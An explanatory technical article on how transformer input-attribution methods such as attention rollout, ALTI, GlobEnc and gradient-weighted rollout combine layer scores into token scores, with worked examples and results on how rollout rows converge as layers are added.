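# How the rule for combining layers changes input attributions in transformers

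## Layers, paths and the need for a combining rule

An input attribution gives each piece of a model's input a score that estimates how much that piece contributed to a given output. For a language model, the pieces are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Someone who wants to know why a classifier labeled a restaurant review negative can compute an attribution and see whether the high scores fall on "not good" or on the name of the dish.

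Transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all current language models, are stacks of layers, each of which mixes information between tokens. A 12-layer model yields 12 tables of attention weights showing which positions drew on which, and only the bottom table refers directly to the input. Getting one score per input token requires a rule for combining the tables. Attention rollout multiplies the weights along every route through the layers and adds up the results. Attention flow treats the weights as pipe capacities and finds the largest flow they allow. Other rules add separately computed parts or average gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. These rules can rank tokens differently for the same model and sentence because each is based on a different assumption about how information travels.

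### Inside one layer

A transformer first turns each token into a vector of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. The vector at a token's position in the sequence after a given layer is that position's hidden state. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe each layer as a series of additions to these vectors.

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes a weight $a_{ij}$ for how strongly position $i$ draws on position $j$. The weights for one $i$ are non-negative and sum to 1. Set out as a table, with a row for each position that draws and a column for each position it draws on, they form the attention matrix. The head then adds transformed copies of the hidden states to position $i$:

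$$\sum_j a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

Here $x_j$ is the hidden state at position $j$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the learned value and output projection matrices. Roughly, $W_V$ selects what the head reads from a hidden state, and $W_O$ sets the direction in which the head writes it.

The layer sums the outputs of all its heads and adds the total to the old hidden state $x_i$. This addition, called the skip connection or residual connection, preserves much of a position's own content even when the position attends mostly to others. A small feed-forward network, the MLP, then processes each position separately and adds its own output. Normalisation steps within the layer rescale the vectors.

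The prediction usually comes from a single position in the last layer, called the readout position. In a model that continues a text, this is the position of the last token. In many classifiers, it is the position of the CLS token, an extra token added to the front of every input so that its hidden state can summarise the rest.

A layer with 12 heads has 12 attention matrices, and most attention-based methods begin by averaging them into one. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020), which introduced rollout and attention flow, does this for simplicity. Each row of the average still sums to 1, but a head that writes a long vector counts the same as one that writes almost nothing. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) lists plain averaging among the approaches that researchers have found unreliable. Its method uses runs with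 parts of the text removed to learn how much weight to give each head.

Even within one head, a large weight does not always mean a large contribution, because the head multiplies the weight by a transformed vector that may be tiny. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) found that heads in BERT, Google's 12-layer language model, give very large weights to the separator token that marks the end of a text segment, but the transformed vectors for that token are short. The rank correlation between weight and vector length for that token was −0.69. In newer models, many heads similarly concentrate their attention on the first token of the text. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that this token's value vector is 3 to 10 times shorter than a typical one in the same head, across five open-weight models from the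 Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral families.

### Why attention in a high layer is not attention to the input

At the input to the first layer, position 7 holds only token 7. Each layer then mixes in information from other positions, so when the readout position attends to position 7 in layer 5, it draws on a mixture produced by the four earlier layers.

Abnar and Zuidema encountered this problem in a six-layer transformer they had trained to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. Given "the key to the cabinets", the correct answer depends on "key", not "cabinets". In their examples, the attention weights above the third layer were close to uniform and showed no readable pattern. They also blanked out each token in turn and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. The average rank correlation between the CLS token's attention and these changes was 0.69 for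 the first layer and between −0.11 and 0.29 for the five higher layers.

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured how much BERT mixes information from different tokens. They took the derivative of each hidden state with respect to every input token and defined a token's contribution as the size of its derivative divided by the sum of the sizes for all tokens. The median contribution of a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% at the sixth and 10.7% at the end. Some other token contributed more than the position's own token to 18% of hidden states at the sixth layer and 30% in the last two layers.

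The same study found that a simple learned linear map could still recover the original token from 93% of the last-layer hidden states. This seems to conflict with the previous result, but both can hold because a hidden state can retain enough information to identify its original token even when most of its content comes from elsewhere. Attribution measures how much of the content comes from each token.

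Later work suggests that token identity fades less steadily with depth in newer models. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to identify the token at each position in Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and other models. The token was easiest to identify in the earliest layers and hardest around the middle. It became somewhat easier to identify in later layers, then harder again near the end. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) say that attention-based explanations implicitly assume token identity persists across layers. They report that this assumption fails by mid-depth but give no figures for the drop.

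Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, for essentially all parameter settings of a text-continuing model, two different prompts never produce the same final hidden state at the last position. That vector determines the entire prompt, so it can't represent the last token alone.

### Scoring a layer and combining the layers

Any method that starts from single layers involves two decisions, and readers often mistake a change in one for a change in the other. The first is how to score a single layer, which means choosing the numbers that go into its contribution matrix. This matrix is a table of how much each position at the layer's input contributes to each position at its output. The second is how to combine these matrices into scores for the input tokens. *Telling BERT's full story* (2020) separates the corresponding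 quantities by measuring how much the previous layer's hidden states and the original tokens each contribute to each head.

The attention matrix is the layer score that takes the least computation, but it omits much of the layer. In *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) list the value and output projections, the normalisation and the MLP among the missing parts. They therefore treat rollout as a diagnostic of how attention spreads rather than a faithful attribution of the whole model.

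How much the layer score matters is clear from a comparison by Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*. They asked what share of a position's new representation comes from other positions in one layer of BERT, and answered it in five ways on the same Wikipedia texts:

| What the layer score includes | Average share from other positions |
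|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% |
| Lengths of the attention vectors | 85.2% |
| Attention weights, with half the total given to the skip connection | 48.6% |
| Vector lengths, with the actual skip connection | 22.3% |
| Vector lengths, with skip connection and normalisation | 18.8% |

The 48.6% figure mostly reflects the assumption that the skip connection contributes half the total, which caps the figure at 50%. When the skip connection's contribution is measured instead, the figure falls to about a fifth.

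Brunner and colleagues' figure of 30.6% seems inconsistent with this, because it means that after a single layer, less than a third of the contribution to a position comes from its own token. Part of the gap comes from how the contributions are added. Brunner and colleagues take the length of each token's derivative and then add the lengths. Kobayashi and colleagues first sum the vectors from all other positions and then take the length of the sum, so vectors that point in opposing directions reduce the total. Neither procedure is a mistake, but they measure different quantities.

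Several well-known methods change only the layer score. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) introduced ALTI, which splits the output of an attention block into one vector per input position and scores each vector by how close it is to the full output. ALTI then combines the layers by the same matrix product as rollout. *GlobEnc* (2022) also keeps the rollout rule but changes the layer score to include the normalisation at the end of the layer. When such a method beats rollout in a test, the result supports the new layer score but is not evidence against multiplying along paths. Other work changes the combining step. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes FlowTracer, which builds its graph from attention but gives the edges capacities and requires the flow into a node to equal the flow out of it.

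### The layered graph and a running example

A combining rule works with a grid of nodes that represents the model. The bottom row has one node for each input token, and each layer adds a row above with one node for each position. Edges connect each node to the nodes it draws on in the row below, and each edge has a weight from that layer's contribution matrix. The MLP adds no edges because it works on each position separately.

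A path is a chain of one edge per layer from the readout position down to an input token. It can stay in one column or switch columns at every layer. With $n$ tokens and $L$ layers, $n^{L-1}$ paths lead to each token. For a 50-token text in a 12-layer model, that is about $5 \times 10^{18}$ paths. A practical rule therefore needs a way to handle them all at once.

The following sections use a much smaller example, with three tokens (a, b and c) and two layers. Any position can draw on any other, as in BERT. In a left-to-right model, a could not draw on b. Position c is the readout position, so only row c of layer 2 matters.

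| Row | Attention to a, b, c | After averaging with the identity |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, position a | 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.7, 0.3, 0 |
| Layer 1, position b | 0, 0.8, 0.2 | 0, 0.9, 0.1 |
| Layer 1, position c | 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.15, 0.1, 0.75 |
| Layer 2, position c | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 |

The right-hand column includes the skip connection as Abnar and Zuidema proposed. If a layer adds attention output to the old hidden states, its effect is roughly $I + A$, where $A$ is the attention matrix and $I$ is the identity matrix, which passes every position through unchanged. Halving the sum makes each row add up to 1 again, which gives $0.5A + 0.5I$. The residual weight, which is the share that a position keeps unchanged through the skip connection, is therefore assumed to be one half. In layer 2, for instance, the attention weight from c to itself is 0.2, so the edge from c to c gets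 $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.6$.

Three paths lead to each token, and two of the nine paths contain an edge of weight 0. The other seven reach token a through position a or c in the middle row, token b through any of the three positions, and token c through b or c.

The top layer puts 0.6 of its attention on position a, but position a gave 0.6 of its own attention to b one layer earlier. Some of the credit that the top layer alone would assign to token a should therefore presumably pass down to b, and the combining rule determines how much. Three rules will rank the three tokens in three different orders from these same attention weights.

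### Four questions for every rule

Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the wider field, that every attribution method makes assumptions and that its scores have meaning only relative to them. Four questions reveal most of the assumptions behind a combining rule.

1. What does an edge weight mean? The edge of 0.3 from c down to a could be a proportion: three tenths of what c holds after layer 2 came from position a. It could also be a capacity, so that at most 0.3 units could have come that way. Abnar and Zuidema trace the difference between their two methods to this choice. In other methods the weight is derived from the length or direction of a vector.

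2. Can information be lost or copied? Each row of an attention matrix sums to 1, but nothing limits how many positions draw on the same one. In layer 1 of the example the attention weights in column b add up to 1.6, against 0.7 each for a and c. Drawing on b doesn't use b up, any more than reading a page removes the words from it. Nor does a small weight imply that a token's identity has disappeared, given what Nikolaou and colleagues proved about the last position. A rule that handles information like a fluid, with a fixed amount to share out, is making a substantive assumption.

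3. Can contributions cancel? Hidden states are vectors, and two large vectors pointing in opposite directions add up to very little. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports such interference in Llama-8B, where the first token's value vector points against those of meaningful tokens and shrinks the head's output. If every entry of a contribution matrix is non-negative, a rule that only adds and multiplies those entries can never show one token undoing the work of another.

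4. Does the score depend on the predicted class? For a given review, the attention matrices are identical whether one asks why the classifier leaned towards "negative" or what spoke for "positive". A rule that uses only those matrices returns a single ranking for both questions. To separate them, a rule has to use something tied to a particular output, such as the gradient of that class's score, and it can then give "delicious" a positive score for one class and a negative score for the other.

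## Attention rollout multiplies along paths and sums over them

Attention rollout averages each layer's attention matrix $A_\ell$ with the identity, as in the right-hand column of the running example, and multiplies the results together with the top layer on the left:

$$\hat A_\ell = \tfrac12 A_\ell + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R = \hat A_L\,\hat A_{L-1}\cdots \hat A_1$$

The row of $R$ for the readout position holds the input tokens' scores. Many later methods keep this product and change only the numbers that go into it.

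### Why a matrix product adds up paths

Abnar and Zuidema justify multiplying the weights along each path by treating an edge weight as the proportion of a node's content that came along that edge. In the example, 0.3 of position c's content after layer 2 came from position a, and 0.7 of position a's content came from token a. The path through position a therefore accounts for 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 of c's final content. A second path to token a runs through position c and accounts for 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. Adding the two paths gives a score of 0.30 for token a.

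| Token | Path through a | Path through b | Path through c | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 | 0 | 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09 | 0.30 |
| b | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 0.24 |
| c | 0 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 | 0.46 |

The scores (0.30, 0.24, 0.46) rank token c first, then a, then b. Nearly all of token c's score comes from the one path that stays in c's column.

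Matrix multiplication does the same sums. An entry of a product of two matrices is a row of the first times a column of the second, which here means adding up over every possible middle position. Repeating this for $L$ layers gives

$$R_{ij} = \sum_{k_1,\dots,k_{L-1}} (\hat A_L)_{i k_{L-1}}\,(\hat A_{L-1})_{k_{L-1}k_{L-2}}\cdots(\hat A_1)_{k_1 j}$$

Each choice of the intermediate positions $k_1,\dots,k_{L-1}$ is one path, and its term is the product of the path's edge weights. The sum can be computed without listing the paths. For a 50-token text in a 12-layer model, multiplying the readout row of the top matrix by the other 11 matrices in turn takes 27,500 multiplications.

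The rule also describes a random walk that starts at the readout position in the top layer. At each layer, the walk moves down to the same position with probability 1/2. Otherwise, it moves down to a position chosen at random, with the attention weights as the probabilities. A token's rollout score is the probability that the walk ends at that token, so the scores are never negative and always add up to 1.

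### What the product assumes about information

Attention rollout treats attention weights as proportions, but a token's weight may not match its share of a head's output. The softmax function makes each row of weights sum to 1, even when no token contains information useful to the head. Heads often put large weights on tokens that contribute short vectors, and *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (2023) notes that this happens particularly with very frequent, less informative words.

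Proportions cause a further problem in left-to-right models, where more positions can attend to early tokens than to late ones. Suppose that every position in a two-layer model attends equally to all the tokens available to it. For three tokens, rollout from the last position gives scores of 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44. The first token scores about a third more than the second, although no head gives it more weight than the other tokens available at the same position. Abnar and Zuidema warn of this bias and recommend normalising by how many tokens each position can attend to before applying their methods to such models.

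Rollout also assumes that mixing is linear, with fixed weights. In a real layer the weights in $A$ depend on the hidden states, so changing one token can change where other positions attend. Rollout uses the weights computed for this input, so a token's attribution leaves out its effect on those weights.

Rollout gives each edge a single number, which cannot record what kind of information passed along it. Suppose a position holds a noun's grammatical number and some information about the topic from an adverb. If the next layer uses only the grammatical number, the adverb contributes nothing along that path, but rollout still gives it credit. Averaging the heads makes this worse, because multiplying the averaged matrices gives equal weight to every pairing of a head in one layer with a head in the layer above. With 12 heads per layer, there are 144 such pairs. DecompX, a later method, preserves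 this information by carrying a whole vector per token through the layers.

The product also leaves out the value vectors and the MLP. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) tries to cover the whole layer with a score called Value Zeroing, which sets one token's value vector to zero and measures how far the layer's outputs move. The missing parts can matter a lot. Multiplying many layers makes the rows of $R$ more and more alike, and in DINOv2-L, a 24-layer image model, they are nearly identical. The model's hidden states nevertheless remain distinct, and *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (2026) concludes that something outside the rollout keeps them apart.

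Paths cannot cancel each other in a rollout. If one path raises a class's score and another lowers it by the same amount, the input token where both paths start gets credit for both. Rollout scores also don't depend on the class. They describe what reached the readout position, and the classifier applied there may use little of it.

Despite all this, some researchers still use and defend the original rule. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) keeps the half-and-half version, arguing that rollout stays closer to the model's computation than a gradient does because attention matrices are part of how the model routes information. That is a fair argument about routing, but the model's decision also depends on what it does with the content it routes.

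Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) provide better evidence that rollout tracks something real in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*. They trained sentiment classifiers while constraining one attribution method to agree with the words that people had marked as reasons. They scored agreement from 0 to 100, where a random order would average 50. Constraining the attention in the top layer raised that layer's agreement from 35.6 to 87.6, but rollout's agreement barely changed (27.9 to 28.2). Agreement for ALTI, which uses the same product with better edge scores, rose only from 59.0 to 68.3. Constraining rollout instead raised its agreement to 89.1 and ALTI's to 87.9, while classification performance fell by about two points. A model can apparently satisfy a constraint on one layer by doing the relevant computation in other layers, which is much harder when the constraint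 applies to the whole product.

### The half given to the skip connection

The residual weight of one half is a convention rather than a measurement, and it can decide the ranking. The running example gives these scores for three choices:

| Residual weight | a | b | c | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.14 | b, a, c |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.46 | c, a, b |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.70 | c, a, b |

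The order of the three tokens reverses completely at a residual weight of about 0.34, where each scores about a third. As the weight approaches 1, almost all the credit goes to the readout position's own token. The rest comes almost entirely from paths that leave that position's column once, so the other tokens rank by the readout position's attention to them, summed over the layers.

Kobayashi and colleagues measured what the skip connection actually carries. They split each output vector of an attention block into a part from the position's own input, $\tilde x_{i\leftarrow i}$, and a part from all other positions, $\tilde x_{i\leftarrow \text{context}}$. The mixing ratio compares the lengths of the two parts:

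$$r_i = \frac{\lVert \tilde x_{i\leftarrow \text{context}}\rVert}{\lVert \tilde x_{i\leftarrow \text{context}}\rVert + \lVert \tilde x_{i\leftarrow i}\rVert}$$

The measured ratio averaged 16.2% in RoBERTa-base, which is similar to BERT-base but trained differently. This is slightly below BERT-base's 18.8%, while the half-and-half rule implies just under 50% for both. Under rollout, the random walk changes column 5.8 times on average on its way down through BERT-base, but it would change only 2.3 times under the measured ratio. Rollout therefore spreads credit much more widely than the vectors do.

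Replacing one half with another constant would not solve the problem, because the ratio varies across models and positions. It averaged 15% in BERT-large and 37% in the much shallower BERT-tiny, and individual positions in BERT-base ranged from 1.3% to 61.3%. BERT also mixes relatively large amounts of context into mask tokens in its middle and later layers. A mask token marks a gap for the model to fill, so it is the readout position in that task, and an average over all positions is a poor estimate of the ratio there.

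*GlobEnc* tested how much the residual weight matters while leaving the product alone. Modarressi and colleagues, who developed the method, removed each position's attention to itself, rescaled the rest of the row, and mixed it with the identity in the measured ratio for that position:

$$\hat A_i = \hat r_i\, A'_i + (1-\hat r_i)\, e_i$$

Here $A'_i$ is the rescaled row and $e_i$ is the identity matrix's row for position $i$. The measured ratio $\hat r_i$ includes both of the layer's normalisation steps. The table gives average rank correlations between the scores and gradient × input, which multiplies each token's vector by the gradient of the correct class's score and takes the length of the result. The correlations are for BERT-base on film reviews (SST-2), on judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), and on hate speech (HateXplain).

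| Edge weights in the product | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights alone | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Attention weights, skip connection fixed at half | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights, measured skip connection | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Vector lengths alone | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Vector lengths, skip connection fixed at half | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Vector lengths, actual skip connection | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
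| The same, with the first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| The same, with both normalisations | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

With attention weights, replacing the fixed half with the measured ratio raises the correlation by 0.32 to 0.43. Part of that gain may come from the vector lengths, because the measured ratios depend on them. But when both versions use vector lengths, changing only the treatment of the skip connection still raises the correlation on SST-2 from 0.48 to 0.73. These correlations are with another attribution method, so the table shows how closely two methods agree but doesn't prove that either is right.

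The same experiments give some support for multiplying the layers. On SST-2, edges that include both normalisations reached a correlation of 0.41 in the last layer alone and 0.77 after multiplication. For vector lengths without the skip connection, multiplication raised the correlation only from 0.40 to 0.44. Multiplication seems to help much more when the edges properly include the skip connection.

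### Changing the edges and keeping the product

GlobEnc's edge score is the length of the vector that one position contributes to another after the attention, the skip connection and both normalisation steps. The score still leaves out the MLP, because the MLP is non-linear and its output does not split neatly into one part per token. The MLP affects the score only through the divisor in the second normalisation.

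Adding detail to an edge score can make it worse. In the table, adding the first normalisation step lowers the SST-2 correlation from 0.73 to −0.21, and adding the second raises it to 0.77. Modarressi and colleagues found that a few dimensions have extreme learned weights in both steps and that these weights counteract each other. They suspect that the two distortions partly cancel, so including only one is worse than including neither.

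ALTI uses a different idea of contribution. Ferrando and colleagues point out that length ignores direction and that a few oversized dimensions can dominate it. They instead ask how close each contributed vector $T_i(x_j)$ comes to the attention block's output $y_i$:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\left(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(x_j)\rVert_1\right)}{\sum_k \max\left(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(x_k)\rVert_1\right)}$$

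The subscript 1 means the sum of absolute values over all dimensions. Suppose three tokens contribute the vectors (3, 1), (1, 4) and (0, −4), which add up to (4, 1). Dividing credit by Euclidean length would give them shares of 28%, 37% and 35%. Their distances from the output are 1, 6 and 9, and only the first is less than the output's own size of 5, so ALTI gives the first token 100% and the other two nothing. This makes sense in that the second and third vectors mostly cancel, but it hides the fact that removing the second token's vector alone would change the output from (4, 1) to (3, −3).

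ALTI then multiplies the matrices $c$ across layers as usual, without adding an identity matrix, because $T_i(x_i)$ already contains the skip connection. In Ferreira and colleagues' unconstrained classifiers, changing only the edges raised agreement with human-marked words from 27.9 for rollout to 59.0 for ALTI, with the same models and the same way of combining layers. Human agreement measures whether an explanation looks sensible, which is not quite the same as whether it is correct. Ferrando and colleagues also found that removing ALTI's top tokens lowered the predicted probability more than removing GlobEnc's (0.317 against 0.174 for BERT on SST-2).

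ALTI's edge weights do not work well on every model. In *SkipPLUS*, Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024) tested rollout-based methods on vision transformers, which treat image patches as tokens. On ViT Base, ALTI produced maps that were almost entirely zero and did worse than random scores. On EVA Large, ALTI was competitive, but GlobEnc's scores vanished. Mehri and colleagues attribute the vanishing scores to repeated multiplication of small numbers and, for ALTI, to clipping at zero. If the rows of each matrix sum to 1, the rows of their product do too, so properly normalised scores cannot all vanish together. They can vanish if an implementation skips the normalisation, or if every contribution to some position is negative and clipping leaves its row all zeros.

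### Weighting the edges by their effect on a class

ALTI gives no separate explanation for each class, a limitation that Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, bring the class in through the gradient. They multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the class score $y_t$ with respect to that weight, set negative results to zero, and average over the heads:

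$$\bar A = \mathbb{E}_h\left[\left(\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial A}\odot A\right)^{+}\right], \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar A R$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. $R$ starts as the identity, and the update runs from the bottom layer to the top. Since $R + \bar A R = (I + \bar A)R$, the final result is

$$R = (I + \bar A_L)(I + \bar A_{L-1})\cdots(I + \bar A_1)$$

This is still a sum over paths. Each path contributes a product, with a factor of 1 for each layer where it follows the skip connection and an entry of $\bar A$ for each layer where it goes through attention.

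In layer 2 of the running example, position c has attention weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Suppose the model has one head and the gradients for the class "negative" are 0.5, −1 and 0.5. The products are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1, and the rule replaces the negative one with zero, leaving 0.3, 0 and 0.1. If the score for "positive" is the opposite of the score for "negative", its gradients have the opposite signs and the result is 0, 0.2 and 0. The two classes therefore get different explanations from the same attention matrix. Heads that have little effect on the class also count for less, which answers Chefer and colleagues' objection that plain averaging distorts the result.

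This update assumes a weight of 1 for the skip connection instead of a fixed half. Gradients usually make the entries of $\bar A$ small, so this weight dominates. Multiplying out the brackets then gives approximately $I + \bar A_1 + \dots + \bar A_L$, and the method behaves much like a sum over layers. For models that combine text and images, Chefer and colleagues wanted a token's own content and its context to count equally. At the steps where one kind of input attends to the other, they therefore rescale the accumulated attention part so that each row sums to 1 before adding the identity.

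Setting negative values to zero removes opposing evidence instead of subtracting it. An edge that suppresses a suppressor may help the class overall, but the rule drops any path that contains an edge with a negative value. *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026), which studies this method under the name GAE, treats it as rollout with gradient weights on a simplified model with only attention and skip connections. The method also does some double counting, because the gradient for an edge in layer 1 already includes everything that happens between layer 1 and the output, and the product then weights the same path again by the edges above.

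### The same sum in feature-level graphs

Researchers who trace circuits inside language models use a close relative of rollout to decide which parts of a graph to keep. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace a model's MLPs with a trained substitute made of features, units that are mostly inactive and often have a recognisable meaning. For a given prompt, they draw a graph whose nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the candidate outputs and error terms for what the substitute fails to reproduce. An edge's weight is the source's activation times the strength of its connection to the target, and it can be negative. They hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed, so the input to each feature is exactly the sum of its incoming edge weights.

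Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge weight $W_{ts}$ from source $s$ to target $t$ and rescale each node's inputs to sum to 1:

$$A_{ts} = \frac{|W_{ts}|}{\sum_u |W_{tu}|}, \qquad B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

Each entry of $A^k$ sums the products of weights over all paths with exactly $k$ edges, just as the rollout product does for $L$ layers. Features can write to any later layer, so paths differ in length and the total must include every power of $A$. Because the graph has no cycles, the powers of $A$ are zero beyond the length of the longest path, so the matrix inverse gives the exact total.

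A node's influence is the average of its entries in the output nodes' rows of $B$, weighted by the probability of each output. The published pseudocode instead multiplies $B$ by the vector of output probabilities, which sums the influence coming out of the output nodes. Those nodes have no outgoing edges, so every score would be zero. Multiplying by the transpose of $B$ gives the average described in the text.

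By default, the algorithm keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence. It then scores each remaining edge by multiplying its weight in $A$ by its target's influence, and keeps the edges that account for 98% of the total score. The pruned graph typically has a tenth of the original nodes and a five-hundredth of the original edges.

Taking absolute values discards the difference between raising and lowering a score. Suppose token t activates two features, one of which raises an output's score by 3 while the other lowers it by 3. Token u activates a third feature that raises the score by 2. The net effect of t is zero, and u accounts for the whole increase. After taking absolute values, t has an influence of 0.75 and u has 0.25. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative weights to zero as an alternative, but this would still give t 0.6 and u 0.4.

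This is a reasonable choice for pruning, because someone trying to understand the mechanism would want to see both of t's features, and a signed sum might delete them. But the influence scores mislead readers who treat them as attributions and conclude that t supported the output three times as strongly as u.

Ameisen and colleagues checked the scores by switching features off on 20 prompts. Influence predicted the change in the model's output better than direct edge weights or activations did. Between pairs of features, influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the earlier one. They used the absolute size of that effect because influence has no sign, so the test did not cover the direction of the effect. The test was more demanding than those applied to most rollout variants because it covered nodes inside the model as well as the inputs.

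Holding the attention patterns fixed brings back the problem of missing how tokens influence where attention goes. In one example, a text mentions an Aunt Sally and later stops at the word "Aunt", and the model correctly continues with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the output but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs essentially useless for many such cases.

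Work from 2026 has mostly changed the pruning around the path sum. *SCAN* (2026), a method for editing facts in a model, derives a similar closed form from one-step attribution scores and requires the norm of the matrix to be below 1. *CIRCUS* (2026) addresses the arbitrary thresholds by pruning the same graph under many settings and recording how often each edge survives. An edge that survives every time is robust to the threshold, but it could still survive only because of the absolute values. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies influence pruning to image-generating diffusion models, with separate thresholds for edges that start in the image and text parts of the network. It reports that pruning leaves about 10 times fewer edges and raises the relative error of the attributions by about 4 percentage points.

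*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) drops the path sum at this step. It prunes each pair of layers separately by the absolute relevance of the edges, to avoid mixing scores that have different scales in different layers. A strong edge can then survive even if it leads to a node with little effect on the output, whereas pruning by influence score would have removed it. Extracting a connected subgraph afterwards fixes part of this problem, but a node can be connected to the output and still have little influence on it.

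## What happens to a rollout as layers are added

Each added layer usually makes the rows of a rollout more alike. If $R_\ell$ is the rollout of the first $\ell$ layers, one more layer gives $R_{\ell+1} = \hat A_{\ell+1}R_\ell$, so every row of the new matrix is a weighted average of rows of the old one. Averages can't be further apart than the numbers being averaged, and they are usually closer together. In a deep model, all output positions can therefore receive almost the same scores, which makes the explanation for position 7 almost the same as the one for position 40.

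Suppose that every layer of the running example used the edge weights of its first layer. The scores for tokens a, b and c would then develop like this:

| Output position | 1 layer | 4 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.70, 0.30, 0.00 | 0.25, 0.64, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.63, 0.25 |
| b | 0.00, 0.90, 0.10 | 0.06, 0.71, 0.23 | 0.13, 0.62, 0.25 |
| c | 0.15, 0.10, 0.75 | 0.23, 0.40, 0.37 | 0.13, 0.63, 0.25 |

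After 16 layers, every row is within 0.003 of (0.125, 0.625, 0.25). Token b ranks first whichever position makes the prediction, although after one layer it ranked last for position c. The rollout loses the differences between readout positions, but the common row still depends on the input, because a different sentence has different attention weights.

### Measuring how far apart the rows are

The Dobrushin coefficient measures the gap between the two least similar rows of a row-stochastic matrix, which is a matrix of non-negative numbers whose rows each sum to 1:

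$$\kappa(P) = \tfrac12 \max_{i,k} \sum_j |P_{ij} - P_{kj}|$$

In the first layer, the rows for positions a and b are (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0, 0.9, 0.1). Their entries differ by 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1, which add up to 1.4, and the distance between the rows is half of that, 0.7. Rows b and c are 0.8 apart, the largest distance between any two rows, so the coefficient of the matrix is 0.8. A coefficient of 0 means that all rows are the same, and a coefficient of 1 means that at least two rows have no nonzero entries in the same column.

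The coefficient is useful for rollouts because it is submultiplicative:

$$\kappa(PQ) \le \kappa(P)\,\kappa(Q)$$

In the example, the coefficient after four layers is 0.32, below its upper bound of $0.8^4 = 0.41$. After 16 layers it is 0.003, and the bound is 0.028. If every layer's coefficient stays below some fixed number less than 1, the coefficient of the product must go to zero as layers are added.

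Biccari and colleagues use this theory to describe what a deep rollout looks like. For a rollout $R$ over $n$ tokens, let $v$ be the average of its rows, so that $v_j$ is the sum of column $j$ divided by $n$. They prove that

$$\kappa(R) \;\le\; \max_i \sum_j |R_{ij} - v_j| \;\le\; \frac{2(n-1)}{n}\,\kappa(R)$$

When the coefficient is small, every row is therefore close to $v$, and the rollout is close to a rank-one matrix whose rows are all $v$. The theorem doesn't restrict how $v$ distributes the scores across tokens. The coefficient is 0 if every row gives all tokens an equal score, and also if every row gives the whole score to the same token.

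### Rollouts of 3 to 20 layers

Biccari and colleagues trained transformers of different depths to predict people's ages from 72 metabolic and clinical measurements, with one token per measurement. They computed a rollout for each person in the test set and averaged the results. The table gives the coefficients of these average rollouts and $R^2$, the share of the variation in age that the model explains. For comparison, the middle column gives the coefficient if every position attended equally to all positions. Only the identity matrices would then make the rows differ, and the coefficient after $L$ layers would be exactly $2^{-L}$.

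| Layers | Measured coefficient | Coefficient with uniform attention | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.125 | 0.694 |
| 11 | 0.00076 | 0.00049 | 0.692 |
| 20 | 0.0000015 | 0.00000095 | 0.689 |

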